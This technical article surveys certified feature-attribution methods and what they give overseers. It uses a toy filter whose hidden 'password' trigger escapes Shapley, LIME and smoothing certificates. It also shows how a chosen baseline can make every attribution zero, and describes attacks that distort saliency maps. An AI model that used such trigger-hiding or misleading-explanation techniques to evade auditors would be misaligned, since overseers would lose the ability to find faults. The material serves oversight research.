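# Provable guarantees for feature attributions and what they give overseers

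## Feature attributions and the form a guarantee takes

A feature attribution is a set of scores showing how much each part of an input contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The parts, or features, can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a message or the columns of a table. When a network labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia, an attribution can mark the patches of the image that the label depended on. Some methods give each feature a number, and others give only a yes or no. Researchers developed these methods because a neural network has millions or billions of numerical parameters, and a person can learn very little by reading them directly.

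Most attribution methods are heuristics that score features by a seemingly reasonable rule, with no proof about what the scores capture. Their results often conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A smaller body of work supplies certificates, which are proofs, or statistical bounds with a stated confidence, that a named property holds over a named set of variations. Certificates interest overseers, people who must judge a model's conduct without having built it to be transparent, such as regulators or a company's safety team. But a certificate can be correct and still concern a property that overseers have little use for.

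### A content filter with a password

A filter small enough to work through by hand makes the methods easier to compare. Its input is a list of eight numbers, one for each word in its vocabulary, and it treats a word as present when that word's entry exceeds 0.5. An ordinary message has a 1 for every word it contains and a 0 for the rest. The filter blocks any message containing at least two of words 1 to 3, unless the message also contains word 8, which works as a password. Words 4 to 7 have no effect. The "block" score is 1 when the filter blocks a message and 0 otherwise.

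The filter blocks message A, which contains words 1, 2 and 3, but allows message B, which contains the same words and the password. The password is a trigger, a normally absent input feature that switches a model to different behaviour. Anyone who could read the rule would spot the password at once, but an overseer who has only a trained network computing the same rule has to find it some other way.

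The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if one feature moved slightly. In a linear model this rate is the feature's coefficient, and the gradient extends the idea to deep networks. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how it can fail, using a network with one input whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets no credit even though the output depends entirely on it. The content filter's output is also level almost everywhere, and at message A its gradient is zero for all eight words.

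Integrated Gradients, which the same paper introduced, adds up gradients along a route instead of taking them at one point. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a neutral input such as a black image, and the method follows the straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$. The score of feature $i$ in a model $F$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

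In practice, 20 to 300 calls to the model are enough to approximate the integral. For a continuous function that is smooth almost everywhere, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The content filter's output jumps from 0 to 1, so this result does not apply. The gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so the scores on message A sum to 0 even though the output changes by 1. Replacing the jumps with steep ramps, identical for every word, gives words 1 to 3 a score of 1/3 each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove new characterizations.

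LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) treats the model as a black box, so it needs no gradients. It makes many altered copies of the input, deleting a random selection of its words or greying out patches of an image. It then runs the model on each copy and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the attribution. On message A, words 1 to 3 get equal positive coefficients, apart from sampling noise. LIME never adds words to the message, so none of the copies of A includes the password.

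Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them a standard tool for explaining models under the name SHAP. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

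With these weights, $\phi_i$ is the average change in the output when feature $i$ is added, if the features are added one at a time in a random order. The formula doesn't specify what it means for a feature to be absent. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the name Baseline Shapley for the variant in which an absent feature takes its value from the baseline.

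### The Shapley values of messages A and B

With a baseline in which all eight words are absent, the block score on message A goes from 0 to 1 when the second of words 1 to 3 arrives. Each of the three is equally likely to be the second, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Word 8 is absent from both the message and the baseline, so its "arrival" changes nothing and its Shapley value is 0.

On message B, word 1 raises the score only if it comes second among the three words and before the password. It comes second with probability 1/3. The password is equally likely to fall in any of the four positions around the three words, and two of those positions are after the second word, so word 1's value is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Words 2 and 3 have the same value. The password lowers the score from 1 to 0 whenever at least two of the three words precede it, which happens half the time, so its value is −1/2.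 The four values sum to 0, which matches the outputs, since the filter allows both B and the empty message.

On B, the password has the largest absolute score. On A it scores exactly zero, so better computation would not change the result. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the meaning of absence is fixed, only one additive attribution has three properties: the scores add up to the output; a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more in every context; and a feature missing from the input scores zero. The last property, which they call missingness, requires the zero on A. An overseer who computes perfect Shapley values for a million ordinary messages, none containing word 8, will get a score of zero for the password every time.

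A different baseline can change this. Suppose the baseline for A contains only the password. Moving to A then means removing the password, which gets a score of 1/2, and adding three words, which get 1/6 each. But choosing this baseline requires already knowing that word 8 is the password. Drawing baselines at random from real traffic hardly helps. If one message in a million carries the password, the password's average score on A cannot exceed one in a million, since removing it changes the block score by at most 1.

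Other definitions of absence have their own side effects. Lundberg and Lee use the expected output given the features that are present, so correlations in the data affect the scores. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and a model that computes $y^2$ and never reads $x$. Because both inputs take the rare value 5 together, the method splits a change of about 22.5 equally between them, and $x$ receives about 11.25. An auditor checking that a model ignores a protected attribute could conclude from such a score that the model uses it. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method of this kind depends on a choice of how to define absence, and that users should report that choice with the scores.

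### Five slots

Certificates also depend on choices. A complete statement of a certificate specifies the model it concerns, the property it establishes, the perturbation set over which the property holds, whether the property holds in every case or with some probability, and the resources needed to obtain the certificate. *FAME* (2026), a method for proving explanations of neural networks, makes some of these choices explicit, for example, by defining an explanation relative to an input, a perturbation domain and a property.

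It is easy to overlook which model a guarantee covers. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) mask features by setting them to zero, to imitate their absence. They replace a classifier with its average output over many randomly masked copies of the input, which is called smoothing, and prove that revealing a limited number of further features leaves the prediction unchanged. The proof applies to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't cover the original classifier if a company deploys that instead. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by testing the original model while revealing random sets of further features, but they obtain a weaker guarantee, which is an estimate of how often the prediction stays the same.

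Smoothing can also apply to the attribution rather than the classifier. Tiny changes to an image can substantially change its saliency map without affecting the prediction. To address this, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, compute the map on many noisy copies of the image and certify a pixel as important or unimportant only when a large enough majority of the maps agree.

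"Probability" has two meanings here. Anani and colleagues make a claim about every image within a certain distance, and their 99.9% confidence accounts for the chance that their random samples were unrepresentative. Jin and colleagues estimate the share of additions that leave the prediction unchanged. At a stability rate of 95%, one addition in twenty changes the prediction, however many samples they draw, and someone trying to change it needs to find only one such addition.

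Computing time varies widely. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, prove that a chosen set of pixels is sufficient, meaning that it fixes the prediction whatever the other pixels do within a given distance. They use a verifier, a program that either proves a property for every input in a region or finds a counterexample. Each query to the verifier is an NP-complete problem, for which no efficient general algorithm is known. Their average time was about two minutes for an image of a handwritten digit and almost three hours for a traffic sign. Computing Shapley values exactly for $n$ features takes about $2^n$ model calls, which is 256 for the content filter and about $10^{15}$ for a model with 50 features. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, reduce this to roughly $n \log n$ calls by accepting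 a bounded error.

| Work | Model | Property | Perturbation set | Every case? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anani and colleagues | Original classifier, smoothed attribution | A pixel stays in, or out of, the top K% | Image changes of Euclidean size up to 0.10 | Yes, with 99.9% confidence | 100 attribution maps per image |
| Bassan and colleagues | Original | Selected features fix the prediction | Other features move within a set distance | Yes | 122 to 10,235 seconds per image, by dataset |
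| Xue and colleagues | Smoothed | Added features leave the prediction unchanged | Up to r further features revealed | Yes | Some accuracy, and many model calls per prediction |
| Jin and colleagues | Original or smoothed | Estimated stability rate is close to the true rate | Up to r further features revealed | No, a share of additions | 150 model calls for an error of 0.1 at 90% confidence |
| Musco and Witter | Original | Estimated Shapley values are close to exact ones | Subsets of features, the rest at the baseline | With a stated probability | About n log n model calls |

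### Faithfulness, and what an overseer wants to know

None of the properties in the table is faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. Researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly to compare it with an explanation, so they rely on proxy tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because the conclusions of these tests can vary across tasks and models.

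An attribution can be certified even if it is completely unfaithful to the model. For example, a method that marks the top left corner of every image as important is perfectly robust, since no change to the image alters its output. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) notes that its own stability score can reach its maximum for a completely unfaithful method. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which certifies explanations in terms of a network's internal parts, warns that readers may mistake a certified explanation for a complete account of the model.

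How much this matters depends on the overseer's job. One job is to review a single decision. If the sender of message A appeals, the reviewer can see from the values of 1/3 each for words 1 to 3 that those words led to the block, and the zero for the password does no harm.

An overseer may also want to search a model for faults that nobody has described in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model, and they give an example in which attributions helped in judging the model. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Explanations of ordinary posts revealed the fault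 because those posts contained the irrelevant words. The same inspection would miss the filter's password, which doesn't appear in ordinary messages.

An overseer may also have to check an explanation that someone else supplies. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction about reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Exact computation does not remove this danger. Suppose the filter's owner has to explain why it let message B through, and picks the password alone as the baseline. Word 8 is then present throughout, the block score stays at 0, and all eight Shapley values are exactly zero, without violating any axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a good use for this kind of baseline. When a bank refuses a loan, a baseline that shares the applicant's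 age attributes the decision to things the applicant could change. An auditor who receives the scores without the baseline cannot tell the two uses apart.

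## Certificates that small input changes leave the attribution map alone

Research on certified attribution maps grew out of an attack on ordinary ones. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (preprint 2017, conference paper 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice. The network still gave each photograph its original label, but the attribution map highlighted different parts of the image. In one example, the network recognised a trailer truck before and after the change, but afterwards the map highlighted a cloud above the truck.

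The attack nudges all the pixels, step by step, in whichever direction changes the map most. After 300 steps, it keeps the image with the most altered map among those that still receive the original label. No pixel value may move by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Ghorbani and colleagues tested the attack on 512 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Even when they moved every pixel up or down by 8 at random, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Integrated Gradients resisted the attacks better than plain gradients did, but the attacks still changed its maps. An altered map could mislead a doctor who uses it to decide where to take a biopsy.

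Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient map is correct for both the original and the altered image, and that the network itself is fragile. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so small input changes can't alter its gradient map. A deep network's gradient varies between inputs, and tiny changes to a very large number of pixel values can add up to a very different gradient. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that tests of attribution methods should therefore compare only inputs that get nearly the same output score. Inputs with similar pixels don't always meet this condition. In one of their examples, slight random noise made the network misclassify about half of the copies of an image. If a network is unstable, a stable map may hide that instability from an overseer.

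### Randomized smoothing

Most certificates for attribution maps use a technique first developed to protect a classifier's labels. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the technique its standard form. The method makes many copies of an image and adds independent noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every pixel value in each copy. It then runs the classifier on all the copies and returns the most common label. This procedure is a new classifier. A small change to the image can change the share of copies that receive each label only slightly, because the noisy copies of two nearby images are statistically hard to tell apart.

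To see how much protection this gives, suppose there are two labels and the original classifier gives label A to a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. An attacker shifts the image by an amount of Euclidean size $d$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Cohen and colleagues ask which classifier, among all those that give A a share of $p$, would lose the most votes from this shift. It turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, A's share after the shift is

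$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The share drops to one half when $d$ reaches

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Any other classifier keeps at least as many votes for A, so A must win for every change smaller than $R$. This holds whatever the network's internals, and no larger radius would be safe for someone who knows only $p$. The radius is about $0.67\sigma$ when $p$ is 75% and $2.33\sigma$ when $p$ is 99%. Nobody can run the network on every possible noisy copy, so the user estimates $p$ from a sample and puts a cautious lower bound into the formula. The result then holds with a stated confidence.

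More noise gives a larger radius for the same share, but it also destroys information. The smoothed ImageNet classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained were right 67% of the time with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 44% of the time with $\sigma = 1$. Smoothing by randomly masking features, which later sections cover, uses the same kind of averaging without Gaussian noise.

### Bounds on the whole map

Averaging was already a popular way to clean up attribution maps. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, and Sarpong and Commey name the instability of raw gradients as one of the main reasons for such methods. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) turned this heuristic into a certificate. The guarantee concerns the top-K overlap, the number of pixels that are among the K highest-scoring both before and after a change to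 the image.

The proof uses the fact that if a score always lies between 0 and 1, and $s$ is its average over copies of the image with Gaussian noise, then a change of size $\rho$ to the image can move $\Phi^{-1}(s)$ by at most $\rho/\sigma$. One pixel can therefore overtake another only if their values of $\Phi^{-1}(s)$ are less than $2\rho/\sigma$ apart. Suppose K is 100 and the gap between the 60th and the 140th pixel is larger than that. Then at least 60 of the original top 100 pixels remain in the top 100. If no pixel from rank 140 or below enters, the only possible new entries are the 39 pixels ranked 101 to 139, so at least 61 of the original 100 remain. If one does enter, all of the first 60 must still be above it.

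The theorem gave useless bounds when applied to SmoothGrad itself. With the usual 50 noisy copies, sampling error alone requires a gap of 0.79 between two scores that both lie between 0 and 1. Levine and colleagues raised the number of copies to 8,192, but the bounds were still too weak. Their solution, Sparsified SmoothGrad, replaces the scores in each noisy map with a 1 for the highest-scoring pixels and a 0 for the rest before averaging. A pixel's average is then the share of noisy maps in which it scores near the top. This produced informative bounds on ImageNet for tiny changes, of size 0.03 with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of that size could shift a single pixel value by about 8 levels out of 255 if nothing else changed.

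In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) aimed to cover attacks that, like the original one, limit the change at each pixel rather than the total change. They rank the pixels in each noisy map, give each pixel points for its rank and average the points across maps. They bound the effect of a change with tools from differential privacy, a theory of how much a randomised result can reveal about its input. For changes of up to 0.03 (about 8 levels) at every pixel, they report a guaranteed overlap of 51%, and 66% of the top pixels survived an actual attack. At 0.04 the guarantee falls to 27%.

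The guarantee against per-pixel attacks looks unsound. The proof calculates how distinguishable two versions of a single noisy number are, but a per-pixel attack changes every number in the image at once, and with independent noise the differences add up. The part of the proof for Euclidean changes uses a standard result and doesn't have this problem. The experiment can't settle whether the guarantee holds, because Liu and colleagues designed the attack against the plain gradient map and reused it on the smoothed one.

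Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average the attribution maps of noisy copies drawn uniformly from a ball around the image. They give a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the averaged maps before and after a change (1 for maps that point in the same direction, 0 for maps at right angles). The balls around two nearby images overlap, so only noisy copies outside the overlap can make the averages differ. On ImageNet the reported bounds run from 0.17 to 0.30, with 100,000 samples and about 15 seconds per image. Even the highest bound allows the two maps to be more than 70 degrees apart.

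Even these weak bounds fail in a simple case. Take a model with one input, whose output rises with slope 1 until the input reaches 0.5 and then falls with slope 1. With noise of up to 1 in either direction, the average gradient is +0.5 at an input of 0 and −0.5 at an input of 1. The two maps have opposite signs, so their similarity is −1, whereas the formula guarantees about 0.45. Wang and Kong attacked 200,000 images of handwritten digits at each setting and never broke the bound, so it may describe typical networks well. But an overseer should treat it as an observed pattern, not a proven guarantee.

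Some researchers try to make maps stable by changing how the network is trained, which gives no certificate. Levine and colleagues found that training a classifier to resist attacks that change its predicted label barely helped. After an attack on the map, 58.5% of the top pixels survived, against 57.3% for an ordinary classifier. Training against attacks on the map itself raised the figure above 80%. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports, by contrast, that training against label attacks typically made maps more stable under input changes, though it could make them less stable under changes that preserve the prediction. A smoothing step inside the network reduced this side effect.

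### Certifying one pixel at a time

A bound on overlap gives one number for the whole image, and a few unstable pixels can drag it down. It also leaves a doctor who looks at a particular spot on the map without an answer about that spot. The method of Anani and colleagues gives each pixel its own certificate. It works with any attribution method, in four steps:

1. Compute the attribution map and mark the top K% of pixels as important (1) and the rest as unimportant (0).
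2. Do the same for many copies of the image with Gaussian noise added.
3. For each pixel, count how many copies gave it each mark.
4. Certify the more common mark if the count shows, at the chosen confidence, that more than a share $\tau$ of all possible noisy copies would agree on it. Otherwise abstain.

The theorem behind this comes from image segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to an object such as a road or a pedestrian. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, faced the problem that one unstable pixel could spoil the certificate for a whole image. They let the procedure abstain on such pixels, and used a common threshold for all the others so that one radius applies to all of them:

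$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

Within that radius, the majority mark of every certified pixel stays the same. The majority may shrink, so the procedure could abstain on a previously certified pixel when rerun on a slightly altered image. It would certify the opposite mark only through sampling error. The certificate covers only the map, so the network's prediction may change within the radius.

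Testing thousands of pixels at once makes it more likely that some will pass by chance, so Fischer and colleagues apply a correction. This makes the test much stricter than $\tau$ suggests. Anani and colleagues use 100 noisy copies and a threshold of 75%, and allow a 0.1% chance of any error. Under the simplest correction, which divides the permitted error among the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, a pixel needs 96 of the 100 votes. At a threshold of 95%, their procedure certified nothing. Even a unanimous vote would have been insufficient, since a pixel with a true share of exactly 95% gets all 100 votes about 0.6% of the time.

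With their standard settings, $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. A 224 by 224 colour image contains 150,528 values. A change of size 0.10 spread evenly over all of them moves each value by about a fifteenth of one brightness level, on the usual scale where 0 to 1 corresponds to 255 levels. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so in practice the certificate covers changing about 650 values by one level each, or a single value by 25 levels. Moving every value by 8 levels, as in the random test by Ghorbani and colleagues, makes a change of size 12, about 120 times the certified radius, so the certificate doesn't cover the attack that prompted the research.

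Later papers certify other objects in similar ways. *Certified Circuits* applies smoothing and abstention to the selection of a network's internal components, and covers edits to a dataset instead of changes to pixels. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) guarantees protection against some attacks on attributions.

### Which attribution methods earn certificates

Anani and colleagues ran their procedure on 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers, four convolutional networks and one transformer. They randomly chose 100 images from those that two of the networks classified with high confidence, so the results may be better than they would be on ambiguous images. They computed each attribution both at the input layer, where every pixel gets its own score, and at the network's final spatial layer, where the scores form a coarse grid, which they enlarged to the size of the image.

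They measured how many pixels the procedure certified and whether the certified pixels were in the right place. To test location, they pasted four images of different classes into a two-by-two grid, computed the attribution for one class, and counted the share of certified important pixels that fell inside the matching image. Pixels marked at random would score 25%. They also removed the certified important pixels and recorded how far the network's confidence dropped. A later section examines this kind of test.

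At the input layer, RISE had the most certified pixels at every radius. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives a pixel a high score if the network recognises the class better when that pixel is visible. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) came second. It passes the output score backwards through the network under rules that keep the total constant. Both methods also located the right image almost perfectly when K was 10%, and removing their certified pixels caused the steepest drops in confidence. Anani and colleagues conclude that these two methods offer the best overall balance. RISE still performed well on the transformer, where methods based on the network's internal activations did poorly, but the researchers did not test LRP on that model.

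RISE's stability is not very surprising, because its map is already an average over random changes to the image. RISE also takes a lot of computation. Each map used 6,000 masked copies of the image, so a certificate based on 100 noisy maps needs about 600,000 runs of the network.

Several gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient, got almost no certificates at the input layer. The axioms that Integrated Gradients satisfies evidently give no protection against noise. Plain gradients also had very few certified pixels there, but got the highest location score on one network. The score is a share of the certified important pixels, so a method can score well with only a few well-placed ones.

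The results reversed at the final layer. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant that keeps only positive gradients, had more certified pixels than any other method on the convolutional networks, and adding noise hardly reduced the number. But their location scores were no better than chance. The maps were nearly constant grid patterns, which Anani and colleagues trace to the way these networks pool neighbouring values. Noise didn't disturb the maps because they hardly depended on the input image. Removing the marked pixels still lowered the network's confidence sharply, probably because removing a regular grid of pixels has that effect wherever the grid is placed.

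An attribution method that always returned the same map, such as one marking the top left corner, would get a certificate for every pixel. A high rate of certified pixels is therefore no evidence that a method's maps are informative, and an overseer who compares methods by that rate alone could pick the least informative one.

### The password under noise

The content filter's Shapley values depend on the message, so they make a better test than a constant map. Suppose message A contains words 1 to 3 and the baseline has all words absent. The three words with the largest absolute scores count as important, with ties going to the lower-numbered word. At $\sigma = 0.15$, noise lifts the password's entry from 0 to above 0.5 in only about 4 copies out of 10,000. In all the other copies the password is absent, scores zero and is marked unimportant. The share of copies with that mark is well above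 the 75% threshold, so the procedure certifies the password as unimportant for every change of size up to 0.10.

The certificate is correct, but it doesn't help find the password. Nothing happens until the entry for word 8 passes 0.5, and adding the word to a real message is a change of size 1. With unlimited samples and a matching threshold, the certified radius would grow to about 0.5, the distance at which the password starts to work.

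Stronger noise can increase the radius. At $\sigma = 2$, the noise scrambles every word. The password is unimportant in about 74% of the copies of message A, either because it is absent or because so few of words 1 to 3 remain that the filter has nothing to block. The radius is then about 1.29, large enough to include message B, which is the same message with the password added. The procedure therefore certifies the password as unimportant in message B, even though B gets through only because of the password. The theorem still holds because it describes the majority map over heavily scrambled messages, and in most of those the password makes no difference.

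## Proofs that the selected features are sufficient

The certificates for attribution maps concern only the map. A sufficient explanation comes with a guarantee about the model's prediction, which can't change while the selected features keep their values. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the input and $D$ the set of inputs that the guarantee covers. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if

$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \in D \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S .$$

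The set of all features always passes this test, so researchers look for shorter lists. A sufficient explanation is minimal if dropping any single feature breaks the guarantee, and smallest if no other sufficient explanation has fewer features. Researchers whose work grew out of formal logic call a minimal one an abductive explanation.

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses the older definition, in which the features outside $S$ can take any value in their range. Much of the work on images instead restricts the domain $D$ to a small ball around the input, where each free pixel value can move by at most $\varepsilon$. This makes proofs easier and excludes the many meaningless images in the full range, but it can also exclude inputs an overseer cares about.

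### The password over two domains

The explanations for the content filter differ greatly between the two domains. The filter blocks message A, which contains words 1, 2 and 3. Over the whole domain, the block is certain only if at least two of those words stay present and word 8, the password, stays absent. The minimal explanations are therefore {1, 2, 8}, {1, 3, 8} and {2, 3, 8}. All of them include the password's absence, although the password's Shapley value on this message was zero. The results differ because the guarantee covers messages with extra words, whereas LIME and Shapley values with an empty baseline only remove words.

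On message B, which the filter allows, the only minimal explanation is the password, word 8. The filter allows any message that contains the password. A set without the password can't be sufficient, because words 1 to 3 would trigger a block if the password were removed.

Ordinary messages that the filter allows are less helpful. If a message contains none of words 1 to 3, the absence of any two of them is enough to let it through, so no minimal explanation mentions the password. An overseer would have to look at blocked messages.

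If the ball's radius is below 0.5, no entry can cross the filter's threshold, so the empty set is sufficient for both messages and the explanation no longer includes the password. The proof is valid, but the ball contains no other real message.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard algorithm starts with $S$ containing all the features. It goes through them in some order and calls a verifier to check whether $S$ would still be sufficient without the current feature. If so, it removes the feature, whose value can vary from then on. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the feature stays. One pass through $n$ features takes $n$ calls and gives a minimal explanation, because a counterexample that kept a feature in $S$ remains valid when later steps remove other features.

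When the algorithm goes through message A in numerical order over the whole domain, it frees word 1, keeps words 2 and 3, frees words 4 to 7 and keeps word 8. To keep word 8, it needs the verifier to produce a counterexample, here a message that contains the password but that the filter allows. This counterexample may be more useful to an overseer than the explanation, since anyone can confirm it by running the filter once.

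Each call takes a lot of computation. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged (active) and turn a negative one into zero (inactive). For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear formula, and a computer can quickly check whether that pattern allows a counterexample, so the search for counterexamples is in the class NP. But $k$ units that could be either active or inactive have up to $2^k$ patterns. The search is also NP-complete, because a network can encode any logical formula, and a fast method for every network would therefore also solve Boolean satisfiability, the standard hard problem in NP.

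Verifiers avoid trying every pattern by computing bounds on the outputs. If the bounds rule out a counterexample, the proof is done. Otherwise, the verifier picks a unit and computes tighter bounds for its active and inactive cases separately. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves the combinations of active and inactive units that one call has proved impossible and reuses them in later calls on the same network.

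### A network small enough to check by hand

Bassan and colleagues illustrate such a proof with a network that has three inputs, three hidden neurons and two classes. At the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the network predicts class 2. To test whether features 2 and 3 are sufficient, they fix both at 1 and let feature 1 vary between 0 and 1. The first hidden neuron computes $2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$, so its value lies between 3 and 5. The second neuron's value has the same range, and the third's lies between 6 and 7.

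The score of class 1 is twice the first hidden value plus the other two, so it lies between 2 × 3 + 3 + 6 = 15 and 2 × 5 + 5 + 7 = 22. The same calculation for class 2 gives a range of 46 to 55. The lowest score for class 2 is above the highest score for class 1, so the pair is sufficient.

It isn't minimal, however, because feature 3 alone is also sufficient, and so is the empty set. The weights behind these ranges give class 2 a lead of $10 - h_1 + 4h_3$, where $h_1$ and $h_3$ are the first and third hidden values. Since $h_1$ never exceeds 5 and $h_3$ is never negative, class 2 wins for every input between 0 and 1. The range calculation can't show this because it bounds the two scores separately. With nothing fixed, it gives overlapping ranges of 0 to 22 for class 1 and 10 to 55 for class 2. A verifier that uses crude bounds can therefore leave unnecessary features in an explanation.

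### Proving on a smaller network

Bassan and colleagues speed up the algorithm by running most of the proofs on a smaller network, a technique called abstraction and refinement. They merge neurons that behave alike and add an error range wide enough to cover the difference. The smaller network therefore outputs ranges that always contain the original network's outputs, so any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

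With features 2 and 3 fixed, merging all three hidden neurons in the small example gives each of them the range 3 to 7. Class 1 then scores 12 to 28 and class 2 scores 31 to 59, so the proof still works. With only feature 3 fixed, the proof fails because the scores overlap, with class 1 at 4 to 28 and class 2 at 17 to 59.

After a failure, the program runs the apparent counterexample through the original network. If the prediction changes there too, the feature has to stay. Otherwise the merging may have caused the failure, so the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. In the example, merging only the first two neurons gives ranges of 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which are precise enough to prove that feature 3 is sufficient. In the experiments, the program starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10 percentage points at each failure. If necessary, it returns to the original network,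 so it ends with the same explanation as the slower method.

The researchers tested this on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The average running time fell by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on GTSRB. With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, the average explanation contained 204 of the 784 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method.

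### Freeing many features at once

Freeing features in batches also saves verifier calls, but features that pass when tested separately may not be safe to free together. On message A, freeing only word 1 is safe because words 2 and 3 are enough for a block, and freeing only word 2 is safe because words 1 and 3 are. If both are free, only word 3 is certain to be present, and the filter may let the message through.

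*FAME* solves this by adding up the worst-case effects of a whole batch. For each rival class $i$, a verifier computes a linear upper bound on how far that class's score can exceed the predicted class's score. Let $b_i$ be the bound at the original input, and let $c_{ij}$ be the most that freeing feature $j$ can add to it. A batch $T$ is safe to free if, for every rival class,

$$b_i + \sum_{j \in T} c_{ij} \le 0 .$$

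So each rival class has a limit of $-b_i$, and each freed feature uses up part of it. In one of the paper's examples, two rival classes have limits of 10 and 20. Three features use 2, 7 and 3 of the first limit and 8, 4 and 3 of the second. Any two of them fit, but all three together use 12 of the first limit, so one cannot be freed. Choosing the largest batch that fits is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard with many classes. *FAME* usually starts with the features that use up the least, and in a single round this came within about nine features of the best batch while running roughly ten times faster.

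The first bounds are often loose because they allow every feature to vary. *FAME* therefore limits how many features can vary at once, frees a batch of them, recomputes the bounds and repeats. The features that remain are minimal only with respect to those bounds, so a final run of an exact tool called VERIX+ removes any that are unnecessary. Compared with VERIX+ alone, the combination shortened the average explanation on three of four small networks, for example from 160 pixels to 114 on one MNIST network. On the fourth, it lengthened the average explanation from 313 features to 333. Running times fell on all four, by 1% to 84%.

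### Verified and sampled explanations

Other programs look for nearly sufficient sets by sampling, which a later section covers. Two well-known ones are Anchors, from the researchers who introduced LIME, and SIS ("sufficient input subsets"). Bassan and colleagues used a verifier to check these programs' results on 100 images from each collection.

| Method | MNIST: sufficient, time | CIFAR-10: sufficient, time | GTSRB: sufficient, time |
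|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.6 seconds | 3%, 1.2 seconds | 17%, 0.1 seconds |
| SIS | 22%, 5 minutes | 0%, 9 minutes | 6%, 1.6 minutes |
| Bassan and colleagues | 100%, 2 minutes | 100%, 20 minutes | 100%, 2.8 hours |

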